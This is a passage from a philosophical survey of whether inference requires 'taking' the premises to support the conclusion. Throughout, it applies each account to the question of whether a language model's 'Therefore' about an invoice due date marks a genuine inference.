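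Boghossian thinks Pettit's belief is still too sophisticated, since Luke would need the concepts of a proposition and of one proposition following from another. Hlobil argues, against both Pettit and Neta, that taking isn't a belief because a thinker can't acquire it by accepting what someone tells her. G. H. Hardy once visited Ramanujan in hospital and remarked that his cab's number, 1729, was dull. Ramanujan replied that it was interesting, because it is the smallest number that is the sum of two positive cubes in more than one way. Hlobil imagines that Ramanujan inferred this in a single step from the cab's number. If Ramanujan had told Hardy that the premise supports the conclusion, Hardy could have believed him and reached the same conclusion, but only by using Ramanujan's testimony as an extra premise, and he still could not have made Ramanujan's inference.

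A defender of the belief account might say that Hardy lacked something besides the taking, such as a disposition to move from the premise to the conclusion. Hlobil replies that even if a neuroscientist installed this disposition at the moment Hardy heard the testimony, Hardy still could not make the inference just by accepting the testimony. This reply is less convincing than the original case, because it is hard to be sure what Hardy could do after such an operation. But the original case applies clearly to models. Suppose a user writes "2 April follows from the invoice date and the term", and the model then prints "Therefore payment is due on 2 April." If the model relied on the user's remark, it did not make the clerk's inference, even though its reply reads exactly like hers.

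### Carroll's regress

The concepts of a proposition and of following can be left out altogether. Perhaps the clerk only needs to believe the conditional that matches her argument, which is B in this list:

> A. The invoice is dated 3 March and payment is due 30 days after the invoice date.
>
> B. If A is true, payment is due on 2 April.
>
> C. If A and B are true, payment is due on 2 April.
>
> D. If A, B and C are true, payment is due on 2 April.

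B is simple enough for a child to believe, but Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue between Achilles and a Tortoise shows what happens if B becomes one of the premises. In a version adapted to the invoice, the Tortoise grants A and asks why she should accept that payment is due on 2 April. Achilles gets her to grant B. She adds B to her premises and asks why she should accept the conclusion on the basis of A and B. Achilles gets her to grant C, that if A and B are true, payment is due on 2 April. She adds C to her premises and asks again, so he offers D. She accepts every conditional he offers but never draws the conclusion.

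A model is in Achilles's position if it prints "Therefore payment is due on 2 April" and then adds "and this follows from the above". It has written one more sentence, and a reader who wondered whether the model took its premises to support the date can wonder the same about the longer text. The added sentence might tell the reader what the text is supposed to establish, and actually checking the count might expose a mistake. But adding the sentence doesn't amount to taking the premises to support the date. Similarly, if a clerk takes her premises to support the date, she does so in drawing the conclusion, whether or not she writes "this follows" at the foot of her calculation.

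Boghossian considers whether the clerk could believe the conditional in the background without using it as a premise. He replies that a premise differs from a background belief in that the thinker bases her conclusion on it. An account of inference should explain what it is to base a conclusion on something, so it can't presuppose that idea. He also doubts that the belief could explain why the clerk is justified in drawing her conclusion, since she would apparently have to infer from the conditional that her step is a good one, and that inference would need explaining too. For a model, background belief is too easy a standard to meet. If a model has beliefs at all, it presumably believes many conditionals like B, including ones that play no part in what it prints.

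Philosophers have long concluded that an argument is different from a conditional. Pavese quotes Bertrand Russell, who wrote in 1903 that the notion of "therefore" is quite different from that of "implies". She agrees but thinks this doesn't explain how anyone manages to give an argument. She bases her own explanation on her view that "therefore" carries a presupposition. When Achilles argues from A to the due date, he presupposes, without stating it, that A supports that conclusion. When the Tortoise challenges the presupposition, it becomes a stated premise. The argument with this added premise has its own presupposition, which the Tortoise can challenge in turn. Pavese considers these challenges uncooperative, because competent speakers already know that such steps are good.

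On Pavese's view, a reasoner can write down any particular presupposition of her argument, but the resulting argument will have another. This contradicts an attractive idea that Pavese finds in Frege and Grice, that a careful reasoner could always write down everything her conclusion depends on.

Pavese applies the same idea to reasoning in the mind. In her example, two wheels are connected so that each turn of the left wheel makes the right wheel turn twice. Four turns of the left wheel therefore produce eight of the right. The doubling helps explain the eight turns, but it isn't another input. She calls it a structural basis of the result. In the clerk's reasoning, the premises are inputs and the taking is a structural basis, so the clerk doesn't need a further taking to connect it to the premises, and no regress starts.

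A model doesn't take its premises to support "2 April" just because something inside it turns "3 March" and "30 days" into that date. The wheels have a structure too, and they don't take anything to support anything. Pavese still thinks of taking as an attitude that can be true or false and that a reasoner can hold for good or bad reasons. So an investigator who found the part of a network that adds days to dates would still need to show that it amounts to an attitude about what supports what. Pavese's account removes an obstacle to people or models having such an attitude, but gives little help in recognising one.

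### Intuitions and answers to "why?"

Perhaps taking premises to support a conclusion is more like seeing than believing. It may be an intuition, meaning that something seems true when one thinks about it. For example, there seem to be more whole numbers than even numbers, even to people who have learned that this is false. The philosopher John Broome holds that when a person reasons, what she does "seems right" to her. On this view, a clerk who infers the due date has the impression that it follows from her premises, much as she might have the impression that a picture is crooked.

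Boghossian finds the intuition account more promising than the belief accounts, because an intuition isn't a premise and because people need reasons for their beliefs but not for their intuitions. But he still can't see how an intuition that the conditional is true would justify the clerk in making the inference. Hlobil argues that intuitions are also too weak to explain why it is absurd to infer something while believing that it doesn't follow. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Someone who knows the illusion can rationally believe that the lines are equal even though they still look unequal. If taking were an intuition, the clerk could likewise rationally infer that payment is due on 2 April while believing that it doesn't follow.

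On this account, a model would need a state in which 2 April appears to follow from the premises. It isn't enough for the date to seem correct, because a due date printed on the invoice could make it seem so. The state also differs from the model's verdict when a user asks whether the argument is valid, since an intuition can persist even after someone judges it to be wrong.

Another suggestion is that the thinker need not have any such state when she makes the inference. It is enough that her beliefs in the premises cause her belief in the conclusion, and that she would give those premises as her reasons if someone asked. Boghossian credits the idea to a conversation with the philosopher Tim Scanlon. It appeals to anyone studying models because they can ask a model for its reasons. Asked about the invoice, most models would presumably answer that it is dated 3 March and the term is 30 days.

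Boghossian replies that what a person would say can't make something her reason. Whether one thing led her to conclude another doesn't depend on what she would say about it later, though an object's beauty may depend on what suitable judges would say about it. Her answer may still be very good evidence of her reason. A model's answer is doubtful even as evidence, because a model that had copied the due date from the foot of the invoice could explain it in the same words as one that had inferred it.

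### Following a rule

Boghossian proposes that a thinker takes her premises to support her conclusion by following a rule of inference. He compares this to following a rule to answer at once any email that calls for an answer. Someone who follows that rule treats the arrival of such an email as a reason to reply. Similarly, someone who follows modus ponens, the rule that leads from *p* and "if *p* then *q*" to *q*, treats the premises as a reason for the conclusion. The proposal explains why people can reason about matters they barely understand. Someone who knows no physics but reads that a Malament–Hogarth space-time has no Cauchy surface, and that *x* is a Malament–Hogarth space-time, will confidently conclude that *x* has no Cauchy surface. The proposal also fits the fact that reasoners often can't say exactly how their premises support their conclusions, since people can follow rules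 that they can't put into words.

It is hard to say what separates following a rule from merely acting in line with it. Suppose the email writer follows her rule because she has it in mind. She must then notice that an email has arrived, see that the rule calls for an immediate reply, and infer that she has to reply now. If every inference consists in following a rule, she needs another rule to make this inference, and another inference to apply that rule, and so on without end.

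Wright (2013), in *Comment on Paul Boghossian, "What is inference"*, argues that the regress threatens even if the thinker is unaware of the rule. Suppose she has a state that registers that the premises support the conclusion, and this state controls the step. If its content is general, she needs an inference to apply it to the case at hand. If its content is specific to that case, it is unclear how she came to be in the state. People can handle an unlimited number of steps of a given kind, so she presumably derives the specific state from something general, which again requires an inference.

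Wright allows that a state might control a step without the thinker having to process its content. A neural network might seem to work this way, since its weights can shape a calculation without the network first consulting a stated rule. But Wright points out that some transitions would then be in order without any taking, and he sees no good reason to deny that inference could be one of them. He therefore drops the Taking Condition.

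Boghossian keeps the condition and considers other solutions. He rejects the view that following a rule is just being disposed to conform to it, because our dispositions are finite while a rule covers an unlimited number of cases, and because following a rule is supposed to explain the disposition. Pavese adds that the depressive has a disposition of this sort, since he regularly moves from happy thoughts to unhappy ones. Another proposal is that the brain encodes the rule and automatic processes carry it out. Boghossian grants that this may be true of reasoning that goes on without the thinker's awareness, but denies that it could describe reasoning in which she is aware, or can become aware, of why she moves from some beliefs to others. He ends by treating rule-following as a basic notion that nobody can analyse without circularity, and suggests that reasoning may be as hard as consciousness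 to fit into a naturalistic view.

An investigator could check whether a model gives the right due date for invoices with unusual dates and terms. Correct answers would be evidence that it isn't relying on remembered cases. But a disposition could produce the same answers, and Boghossian thinks a disposition is not enough for taking premises to support a conclusion. The investigator would also need to know whether the model is aware, or could become aware, of why it chose 2 April.

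### Taking as part of the inference or the belief

Hlobil thinks the accounts so far go wrong by treating the taking as something that has to be added to the thoughts on either side of a step. He starts from Frege's view of judgement. The clerk can wonder whether payment is due on 2 April, suppose that it is, or judge that it is. The proposition is the same each time. When she judges it, she acknowledges it as true without adding a second judgement that it is true. Hlobil says that she attaches a force to the proposition. He thinks that when she infers, she similarly attaches an "inferential force" to a whole argument, and that this act is her taking the premises to support the conclusion.

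Because taking the premises to support the conclusion is the same act as inferring it, the clerk doesn't need to justify the taking before she can infer, and no regress begins. Because the taking isn't a belief, nobody can pass it on by testimony. And because inferring commits her to the step much as judging commits her to the truth of what she judges, she can't comfortably infer the date while believing that it doesn't follow. Luke can do all this without the concept of support, as long as he would feel a tension if he came to think that the bicycle had nothing to do with where Drew was hiding. Hlobil also claims that nobody can believe all the premises of an argument, attach inferential force to it, and not believe the conclusion.

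Hlobil presents his account as an attractive option and doesn't claim to have proved it. He characterises inferential force mainly by its effects on a thinker's other attitudes, which tells us what to expect when someone takes premises to support a conclusion, but not what could produce that taking. He also sets aside the "because" in the Taking Condition. Pavese would object that taking, on this account, has no proposition as its content, so it can't be true or false. Whether this matters depends on whether criticising reasoning requires criticising an attitude to a proposition. Hlobil thinks the tension in the reasoner's own mind is enough to make the reasoning open to criticism.

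To apply Hlobil's account to a model, we would look at how the things it accepts fit together. If the model accepts both premises and makes the step, it should accept 2 April as the date. If it comes to accept that the premises don't support that date, it should be under pressure to give up the step. A model that merely apologised whenever a user objected would look similar.

On a related proposal, taking the premises to support the conclusion is part of the resulting belief. To believe something is to take it to be true and to take oneself to believe it, and if one believes it because of an inference, it is also to take one's reasons to support it. So the clerk doesn't need an additional belief about her premises in order to believe, because of them, that payment is due on 2 April. This avoids both the regress and the demand for sophisticated concepts. Whether a model takes its premises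 to support its conclusion then depends on whether it believes that payment is due on 2 April and holds that belief because of an inference, and the proposal doesn't include a way to find out.

### Built-in rules and feelings of reliability

Two further accounts start from psychology. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's *Inferential Transitions* (2017) claims that Boghossian concentrates too much on conscious reasoning. It cites an experiment in which people saw a sentence of the form "if *p* then *q*" for 2.5 seconds and then saw *p* for 50 milliseconds, hidden between other images so that they did not notice it. This made *q* easier to process, but showing them *q* in the same way did not make *p* easier to process. The people seem to have applied modus ponens without being aware of it.

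On their account, a step from one mental representation to another is a basic kind of inference if it meets three conditions. Both representations have parts, as a sentence does. The mind's architecture includes a rule that applies to the first representation because of how its parts fit together and yields the second. And nothing else intervenes in the step. For instance, a mind might have a rule that leads from "X is an AN" to "X is an N", where A is any adjective and N any noun. When a person with such a mind thinks that Bertha is a brown cow, she will go on to think that Bertha is a cow.

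A rule belongs to the architecture if the system conforms to it whenever the "if" part applies, unless something below the level of beliefs and desires interferes, such as a limit on memory. The person doesn't have to represent the rule, so Carroll's regress doesn't arise. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that she still appreciates the rule implicitly, since she draws the conclusion because of it.

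Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum then add a richer kind of taking. A logician with radical views might reject modus ponens even though it is still part of her mental architecture. She thinks that apples are red and that red things are coloured, and her mind moves to the thought that apples are coloured. If asked about this step, she would disown it, whereas someone with ordinary views would endorse it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum define this readiness to endorse a step as a disposition to form a thought that links premise and conclusion by the concept "therefore". Like Neta, they give the concept an important role, but for them it represents one fact as supporting another, without representing the thinker's beliefs. It also differs from "if", because a person who thinks "the apple is red, therefore it is coloured" is committed to the apple's being red.

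For engineers, a model's "architecture" usually means the layout they fix before training. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's definition concerns how a system moves between representations, so a rule that a network learned in training could count as part of its architecture. But the rule would have to operate on the structure of the representations, whatever they were about, and withstand interference from the model's other beliefs and goals, if it has any. If an instruction to ignore logic were enough to stop a model from following modus ponens, that would be some evidence that the rule wasn't part of its architecture in their sense.

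Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that the step from "apples are red" to "apples are coloured" is an inference only if the thinker also represents that red things are coloured, because the form of the first thought doesn't guarantee the second. The form of "3 March" and "30 days" doesn't guarantee the invoice's due date of 2 April either. So a model's step to that date is an inference only if the model represents something about the calendar and uses it. For explicit taking, the model would also have to be ready to form the thought that links the premises to the conclusion, and printing "Therefore" shows that it is ready only if the word expresses such a thought.

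Shea looks for something between a rule that simply operates and a belief about the step. He argues against Boghossian's later view that taking is a tacit background belief that the thinker can state if challenged. Shea objects that a background belief doesn't explain why a good step feels different from the depressive's step when it happens. He also doubts that ordinary people could state a justification for reasoning with "if" or "and" unless they had taken a philosophy class.

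His alternative draws on experiments about how people monitor their own mental processes. People who judge which way a cloud of dots is moving have a sense of confidence that tracks, roughly, how accurate they are. People trying to remember something often have a feeling that they know it, which predicts whether they will recall it. Animals and infants show similar abilities, so these feelings don't seem to require concepts such as belief or accuracy. Shea proposes that conscious steps in thought come with a feeling of this kind, which he calls a feeling of reliability. Compare these two arguments:

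- If the card is green at the top, it is red at the bottom. It is green at the top. So it is red at the bottom.
- If the card is blue at the top, it is yellow at the bottom. It is not yellow at the bottom. So it is not blue at the top.

Both arguments are valid, but most people find the one about the green card smoother. Shea suggests this argument produces a stronger feeling of reliability. The feeling affects how much confidence the thinker has in the conclusion and whether she stops to reconsider. Experience adjusts the feeling, for instance when a pattern of reasoning leads to contradictions or when other people object. Shea thinks the feeling represents the present step as reliable, without using any concepts. He doesn't require a further state to monitor the feeling, so there is no regress.

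The evidence for this is indirect. Most of the relevant experiments measure how right a conclusion feels, whereas Shea's feeling is about the step to the conclusion. He argues that the step's reliability probably contributes to how right the conclusion feels, which would explain why people are more confident in conclusions that follow validly. The feeling also fits the Taking Condition only loosely. It is the same whichever pattern of reasoning produces it, and on Shea's account the premises, not the feeling, dispose the thinker to draw the conclusion. The feeling arises along with the step and affects whether she relies on that step. Shea leaves open whether the feeling is part of what makes a step an inference.

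A model's counterpart to such a feeling would be an internal signal, generated by the step itself, that tracks how reliable steps of that kind have been and influences whether the model carries on or checks its work. The probability that a model assigns to "2 April" would be a poor substitute, since it could be high merely because the date was printed on the invoice. Shea also takes such feelings to be conscious in people, so an investigator could find a signal with the right effects and still not know whether the model feels anything.

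### What to look for in a model

The table sets out what an investigator would have to find on each account, along with something that she might mistake for it.

| Account of taking | What to look for in a model | What would fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Belief about one's own judgements | A representation of some of its judgements as supporting another | Printing "I have established that" |
| Judging "P and therefore Q" (Neta) | A judgement that one of its beliefs justifies another | Printing "therefore" |
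| Belief that one proposition follows from others (Pettit) | Asking whether the conclusion follows, with the answer guiding what it concludes | Printing "this follows" after good and bad steps alike |
| Belief in the matching conditional | Acceptance of "if these premises, then this conclusion" | Accepting the conditional without using it |
| Structural presupposition (Pavese) | An attitude to the support that shapes the step without being a premise | Machinery that merely produces the right date |
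| Intuition | A state in which the conclusion appears to follow | The conclusion's merely seeming correct |
| Readiness to cite the premises | The answer it would give to "why?" | On Boghossian's objection, the answer itself |
| Following a rule (Boghossian) | Guidance by a general rule, with at least possible awareness of why it makes the step | Regular behaviour that fits the rule |
| Inferential force (Hlobil) | A commitment to the step that conflicts with doubt about it | Giving way whenever a user objects |
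| An aspect of believing | A belief in the conclusion that it holds because of an inference | Printing the conclusion |
| Rule in the architecture (Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum) | Steps that depend on the structure of its representations and, for explicit taking, a readiness to endorse them | A learned link between particular contents |
| Feeling of reliability (Shea) | A signal about the step that affects whether it relies on the conclusion | High confidence in the conclusion alone |

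## Whether inference requires taking at all

Some philosophers think that a person can infer without taking her premises to support anything. If they are right, an investigator could search a model for every state in the table above, find none, and still not know whether the model had inferred the due date.

The disagreement extends to the word "therefore", which Boghossian treats as a sign of taking. McHugh and Way (2016) reply in a note in *Against the Taking Condition* that "so" may simply mark that the speaker is making an inference. On their reading, a clerk who writes "Therefore payment is due on 2 April" indicates that she is inferring the date, which leaves open whether she has any thought about what supports it. They see no reason to prefer Boghossian's reading unless there is some other reason to accept the Taking Condition.

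### Three weaker conditions

For McHugh and Way, someone who takes her premises to support a conclusion represents them as supporting it, through a belief, an intuition or some other attitude with that content. Treating the premises as support only requires using them in a way that would be appropriate if they did support the conclusion. A person who walks across a frozen pond treats the ice as thick enough, though she may not have thought about its thickness. McHugh and Way accept that people who infer treat their premises as support, but deny that inference also requires representing them that way.

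They also separate the Taking Condition from three claims that are easy to confuse with it. Applied to a clerk who infers 2 April from the invoice date and the term, the four claims are:

- Taking Condition: she represents the date and the term as supporting 2 April, and she draws her conclusion because of this.
- Consequence Condition: she represents them as supporting 2 April, but this need not explain why she drew the conclusion. She may count as taking them to support it simply because she reasoned from them.
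- Commitment Condition: she is committed to taking them to support 2 April, whether or not she does.
- Negative Condition: she does not take them to fail to support 2 April. She may have no view on the matter.

People can be committed to things they have never thought about. Anyone who believes that the invoice is dated 3 March is committed to its not being dated 4 March, 5 March or any other day, without holding a separate belief about each. McHugh and Way explain the clerk's commitment using Hlobil's point that it would be irrational to infer the date while denying the support or suspending judgement on it. They accept this version of the Commitment Condition and leave open whether the Negative Condition is true. They are more doubtful about the Consequence Condition, which still requires every reasoner to have thoughts about support. That condition may handle the regress better, as the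 philosopher Markos Valaris has argued, because the inference comes first and the taking follows from it.

### Whether taking explains anything

The case against the full condition starts from three problems. Boghossian himself discusses two: children seem to lack the concept of support, and a taking that acts as a further premise starts Carroll's regress. McHugh and Way add a third, about what could make a taking reasonable. Suppose a detective believes that the fingerprints on a weapon support the conclusion that the butler did it. She can see the fingerprints, but she can't see the relation of support. She may know the general principle that people's fingerprints on a weapon are evidence that they used it, but she apparently has to make an inference to apply it to this butler. If that inference needs a taking of its own, the same question arises about what makes that taking reasonable.

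Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, thinks he can now stop the regress at both ends. A thinker enters a basic state of taking through an intuition, such as the vivid impression that whenever premises of a certain form are true, the conclusion must be true. The state can then guide her to the conclusion without a further inference, much as a tennis player's intention to play a backhand if the ball comes to his left guides his stroke. Smithies doubts the comparison. The player hits a backhand because he believes the ball is coming to his left, and this belief combines with his conditional intention to produce an intention to hit a backhand now. That looks like an inference too quick to be conscious. Smithies claims only that nobody has produced a convincing example of a taking that guides a thinker in Boghossian's way, not that there could never be one.

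Despite these drawbacks, the taking condition might still be justified if it explained things that nothing else explains. McHugh and Way offer another explanation for each proposed example. For instance, Boghossian holds that nobody can infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the Peano axioms because nobody can directly take the axioms to support it. If nobody can do that because there are limits to how irrational a person can be, the same limits would rule out the inference, and the explanation wouldn't need to mention taking.

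They also reject his explanation of the difference between deductive and inductive reasoning. People can intend to reason deductively or inductively, but they can also reason with no view on whether their premises guarantee the conclusion or only make it likely. If that is right, a model might infer the due date even if there is no fact about which kind of support it takes the invoice to give.

A bad inference seems wrong even when its premises and conclusion are true. One explanation is that the reasoner has wrongly taken the premises to support the conclusion. McHugh and Way think a simpler explanation is that inference has its own standards, because its point is to get from truths to further truths. If a person can take premises to support a conclusion without drawing it, then wrongly taking them to support it is a separate error from making the bad inference. The Taking Condition accounts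 for the first error but not the second.

Boghossian also claims that reasoning is something people do with an aim. On a common view of action, a person with an aim does whatever she believes will promote it. On this view, the clerk draws her conclusion because she believes this will give her the right date, which would explain why she needs a belief about support. McHugh and Way reply that choosing a means to an end is itself reasoning, so it would need its own aim and its own belief about means, and so on indefinitely. Reasoning may still be active, but this view of action can't explain how.

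Smithies argues that taking doesn't even distinguish inference from the case of the depressive whose happy thoughts bring on gloomy ones. Suppose the depressive mistakenly takes his having fun to support the conclusion that the world is full of suffering, and this state causes him, by mere association, to believe that he is the King of Spain. He hasn't inferred that he is the King of Spain, and Smithies sees no reason to judge differently if the same association instead produces the belief that the world is full of suffering. Similarly, finding a representation of support inside a model that helped to cause "2 April" wouldn't by itself show that the model inferred the date, because the representation might have caused that output by association.

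These replies weaken the arguments for the Taking Condition but don't refute the condition. A defender could say that one assumption that explains everything on the list is better than separate explanations for most of it. The answer to the depressive also depends on an account of the right way for one belief to cause another, which McHugh and Way don't give in this paper. Clear cases of inference without taking would be stronger evidence against the condition.

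### Inferring without knowing how

Smithies offers apparent examples of inference without taking. In one, a cyclist hears a forecast of rain and goes to bed wondering whether her friend will cancel their ride. She wakes up knowing that he will. She never consciously thought the matter through or considered whether her premises supported her conclusion. Yet her knowledge depends on what she knows about the weather and her friend. If she had merely guessed that he dislikes rain, she wouldn't know that he will cancel.

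Boghossian could say that the cyclist has only a reliable belief, but this concedes a lot to scepticism. He could say that her other beliefs merely caused the answer to come to her as an intuition, but then it is hard to see why those beliefs have to be knowledge. For quick and effortless inferences, he prefers to say that the taking is tacit. Someone who has learned to unlock a phone no longer rehearses the instructions, but they still guide her, and she can recall them if something goes wrong.

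Smithies thinks that a tacit taking could only be a disposition to believe, if the question arises, that the premises support the conclusion. He grants that reflective adults usually have such dispositions, but sometimes only because they are already disposed to make the inference. To evaluate an argument, people often suppose that its premises are true and see whether they would then accept the conclusion. In these cases the readiness to infer explains the belief that the premises support the conclusion, whereas the Taking Condition requires the taking to explain the inference. Tacit takings also raise a problem about justification, because Boghossian stops the regress with intuitions, which are conscious, and a mere disposition to have an intuition doesn't justify anything.

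Siegel, in *Inference without Reckoning*, goes further and describes people who could not say what they were responding to. Someone in a post office queue listens to the clerk and is struck by the thought that he is kind. She is responding to his tone of voice, his expression and the way he handles the parcels, but she couldn't identify these features or link them to kindness. Another person, who usually eats three slices of pepperoni pizza, suddenly finds it disgusting after one. Without knowing it, he is responding to the salt and the greasy look, to having learned that someone he dislikes loves pepperoni, and to moral arguments against eating meat. Siegel counts both as inferences because each conclusion is better or worse depending on what it rests on. For example, a disliked person's love of pepperoni is a poor reason to avoid it.

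Siegel considers two ways these people might still be taking their premises to support their conclusions. The person in the queue might think that something or other about the man shows he is kind. But his particular tone and manner lead her to her conclusion, not that vague thought. Alternatively, she might represent, in a way she can't discover by reflection, that his tone and manner support the conclusion. That is consistent with the story, but Siegel finds it hard to say what this representation adds to the person's response to the tone and manner.

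Siegel proposes that inferring is a distinctive way of responding to information, and that a person can acknowledge support simply by responding in this way. She compares it with anger, which can be fitting even when the angry person can't say what provoked it. She doesn't analyse the response further, but she gives examples that lack it. A person can know that a café closes on Mondays and still plan to have lunch there on Monday, because she doesn't respond to what she knows. Someone who thinks "Sixteen people fit in this room" may go on to think "Sixteen days till the next full moon" because of the rhythm and sound of the words. Someone who believes there are pelicans nearby may therefore look out for them and come to believe she is seeing one, but she believes this because she sees it, not because she inferred it.

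The post office case is less secure than the cyclist's. Siegel assumes that the person in the queue doesn't simply see that the man is kind, but anyone who thinks people can perceive kindness in a face will say that no inference took place. The cyclist can't have perceived that her friend would cancel, so a defender of the Taking Condition has to rely on tacit taking in her case.

If either of these cases is a real inference without taking, a model's "Therefore" could also mark a real inference when the model has no state of taking to express. On Siegel's view, the model would have to respond to the information in "3 March" and "30 days" to infer the date. On the rival explanations, it either doesn't respond to that information or responds to something else. For example, a model might produce the third sentence to complete the familiar rhythm of two short statements followed by "Therefore",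 much like the person who moved from the room to the moon. A model could also infer the date correctly and give a mistaken account of how it did so, as the person at the post office might.

### Children, apes and machines

The objection that the Taking Condition is too demanding is most pressing for small children and animals. Smithies imagines a toddler who hears the front door open and says "Dada!", and a dog that fetches its ball when it recognises who is at the door. Both seem to know who has arrived, and it is hard to see how they could know it except by inference, yet neither is likely to have a concept of support.

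Boghossian responds by grading the things that people call inference. At the highest grade, 2.0, a person considers a premise, asks what else it gives her reason to believe, sees that something follows, knows why it follows, and draws the conclusion for that reason. At 1.75 she doesn't know which principle makes the step a good one. At 1.5 the conclusion comes quickly and without any apparent thought about support, as when someone who remembers last night's rain concludes that the streets are wet. Children's inferences are at 1.25, because a child may not be able to think about support. Below these he lists the reasoning that people attribute to animals, the visual system and machines.

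He then asks which of these epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, should group together. To qualify, the thinker must make the premises her reason for the conclusion, her belief must be open to assessment as resting on good or bad reasons, and it must be appropriate to hold her responsible for reasoning well or badly. All the human grades qualify, including 1.25. People tell children not to jump to conclusions, and he suspects that children grasp a simple notion of one thing's following from another at about three or four. Animals don't qualify because they don't seem able to do otherwise than they do. Machines don't qualify because nobody holds them responsible for their reasoning, though people might blame their designers, builders or users.

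By this standard, a model's "Therefore" never marks an inference, whatever happens inside the model. But the standard rests on a practice of assigning blame, and Boghossian says that he is stipulating which notion of inference interests him. Smithies thinks that the argument from responsibility proves too much, since animals and toddlers act for reasons, good and bad, though nobody blames them for their actions. They lack the ability to reflect on their reasons and correct themselves, but they could still infer without it. So if Smithies is right, the fact that nobody blames a model leaves open whether it makes inferences.

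In *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, Melis (2026) tries to keep a form of taking that animals could have. He discusses an experiment in which an ape sees an experimenter hide food behind a screen, in one of two cups. The experimenter then removes the screen and shows that one cup is empty, and many apes immediately choose the other. In a 2023 study that Melis discusses, chimpanzees chose correctly in 95% of trials. When there were three cups, with one piece of food certainly in the first and another in either the second or the third, they picked the certain cup only 51% of the time. The researchers took this as a reason to doubt that logic explained the success with two cups. Melis replies that the harder task also requires comparing probabilities, and that failing a hard problem is weak evidence about how someone solves an easy one. Similarly, a model's error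 in dating an invoice that involves a public holiday is weak evidence about how it dates a simple one correctly.

Melis's unreflective taking has an outer and an inner part. From the outside, a thinker who takes her premises to support a conclusion would base it on them only if they gave it reasonable support, and she gives it up if she loses a premise and has no other grounds. Melis adapts an example about a football fan, Sam, who dislikes Real Madrid so much that she would conclude from almost any belief that they had lost. When she concludes this from Barcelona's victory on a day when the two teams played each other, her premise does support her conclusion, but she isn't sensitive to that. From the thinker's own point of view, taking is a feeling about the inferential step, like the feeling of reliability that Shea describes. The feeling has no propositional content, so it doesn't need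 a further taking to support it.

This avoids the regress and allows that apes and toddlers can infer, but it may do little to rescue the Taking Condition. McHugh and Way define taking as representing the premises as support. A disposition to respond to good premises, together with a feeling that doesn't represent them as support, is closer to what they call treating, which they already accept. The outer part can still guide an investigator. A model that prints "Therefore payment is due on 2 April" after any two sentences about an invoice is in Sam's position. The inner part is much harder to apply to a model.

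### The absurdity of denying one's own inference

Suppose a clerk writes:

> The invoice is dated 3 March and the term is 30 days. Therefore payment is due on 2 April. But the date and the term don't support that.

Somebody might accept each statement about the invoice, yet the clerk seems to take back in the last sentence what she said in the one before. Hlobil, in *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference*, calls this the Inferential Moorean Phenomenon, after the philosopher G. E. Moore, who noticed the oddity of remarks like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Hlobil claims that it is either impossible or seriously irrational to infer a conclusion and judge at the same time that the inference isn't a good one. He restricts this claim to fairly simple steps. A mathematician can rationally suspect a mistake somewhere in a long proof, as long as she can't point to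 the step.

Hlobil proposes that explaining this absurdity should replace the Taking Condition as the test of a theory of inference. The Taking Condition attributes an attitude to everyone who infers, whereas Hlobil claims only that a person can't sanely hold a particular combination of inference and judgement. His claim is harder to deny, and it doesn't depend on the unclear word "taking", which theorists can define to suit their own theories. He also thinks it explains why the Taking Condition seemed obvious. When people try to imagine someone who infers without taking her premises to support her conclusion, they end up imagining the clerk above.

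This is puzzling because the clerk's last sentence has a content, while an inference is a transition and doesn't seem to have any content that a judgement could contradict. Hlobil argues that neither Boghossian nor Wright solves this puzzle. Wright, for example, treats inferring as a case of acting for a reason, so he would have to explain why it is absurd to act for a reason that one believes to be bad, which is the same puzzle.

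McHugh and Way think they can explain the clerk's irrationality without appealing to taking. If inference aims at truth, she is knowingly using an unreliable means to her end. They add that it is just as odd to say "Payment is due on 2 April, but I have no reason to believe it", yet this doesn't show that every belief requires a further belief that there is a reason for it. If every belief required one, anyone who held one belief would need infinitely many.

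Hlobil (2018), in *Goodness-Fixing Isn't Good Enough*, replies that this explains too little. A gambler who confidently believes that a coin is due to land heads after a run of tails can be irrational without noticing it, whereas the clerk must notice a clash if she is conscious of what she is doing. Having an aim doesn't produce a clash of this kind. Human vision is supposed to represent the world accurately, and it adjusts to serve that end. For example, people who wear inverting glasses for several days come to see the world the right way up again. Yet a person can disbelieve what she sees, as with the Müller-Lyer lines, without any absurdity. Hlobil suspects that the aim-based explanation works only if the reasoner also represents her step as serving her aim, which would reintroduce taking. He allows that McHugh and Way could deny that a theory of inference has to explain the absurdity.

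That exchange leaves the Taking Condition unproved, but Smithies agrees with McHugh and Way that it is irrational to infer a conclusion while denying that the premises support it. This is enough for the Commitment Condition. Suppose a model prints the invoice text, and when the user asks whether 2 April follows, it prints "No, the term doesn't settle that" and repeats 2 April as the due date, still with "Therefore" in front. A person who did this would be irrational by her own standards. In the model's case, the denial and the "Therefore" may be no more than two incompatible pieces of text, like a page that one author wrote and another annotated. They are conflicting commitments only if someone or something has undertaken both.

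If commitment is what matters, whether the model infers depends less on which states it was in when it printed "Therefore" than on whether it is answerable for the word. That means asking whether a user can properly demand a justification from it, and whether it owes a correction when the justification fails. Printing an apology doesn't settle this. The responsibility might instead belong to the company that offers the model or to the person who uses the text. A clerk who copies the three sentences into a letter to the supplier takes responsibility for the "Therefore", and she has to answer if the supplier asks why payment isn't due sooner.

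## When a word expresses a state of mind and when it copies

When a clerk copies a model's "Therefore" into a letter, whether the word expresses her own conclusion depends on what "express" means. It can mean that a state of mind produced the word, that the word by convention presents its user as being in that state, or that using the word commits the user to something. People who disagree about whether a model's "therefore" expresses anything may partly be using "express" in different senses.

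### Three senses of "express"

A wince expresses pain in the first sense, because the pain makes the person wince. The clerk's own "Therefore" expresses a state of mind in this sense if she wrote it because she took the date and the term to support 2 April. Scheduling the payment for 2 April could express the same state of mind without words.

Saying "I'm sorry" presents the speaker as sorry even when she isn't, which is why an insincere apology can fool people. *The Polite Liar* (2025), a paper on why models print confident falsehoods, treats assertion similarly. Anyone who asserts something presents herself as well placed to make the claim, so a model that prints "The meeting is at 3 PM" with no access to a calendar gives the false impression that it is well placed to say so, whether or not the time is correct. "Therefore" also presents its user as accepting that the conclusion follows.

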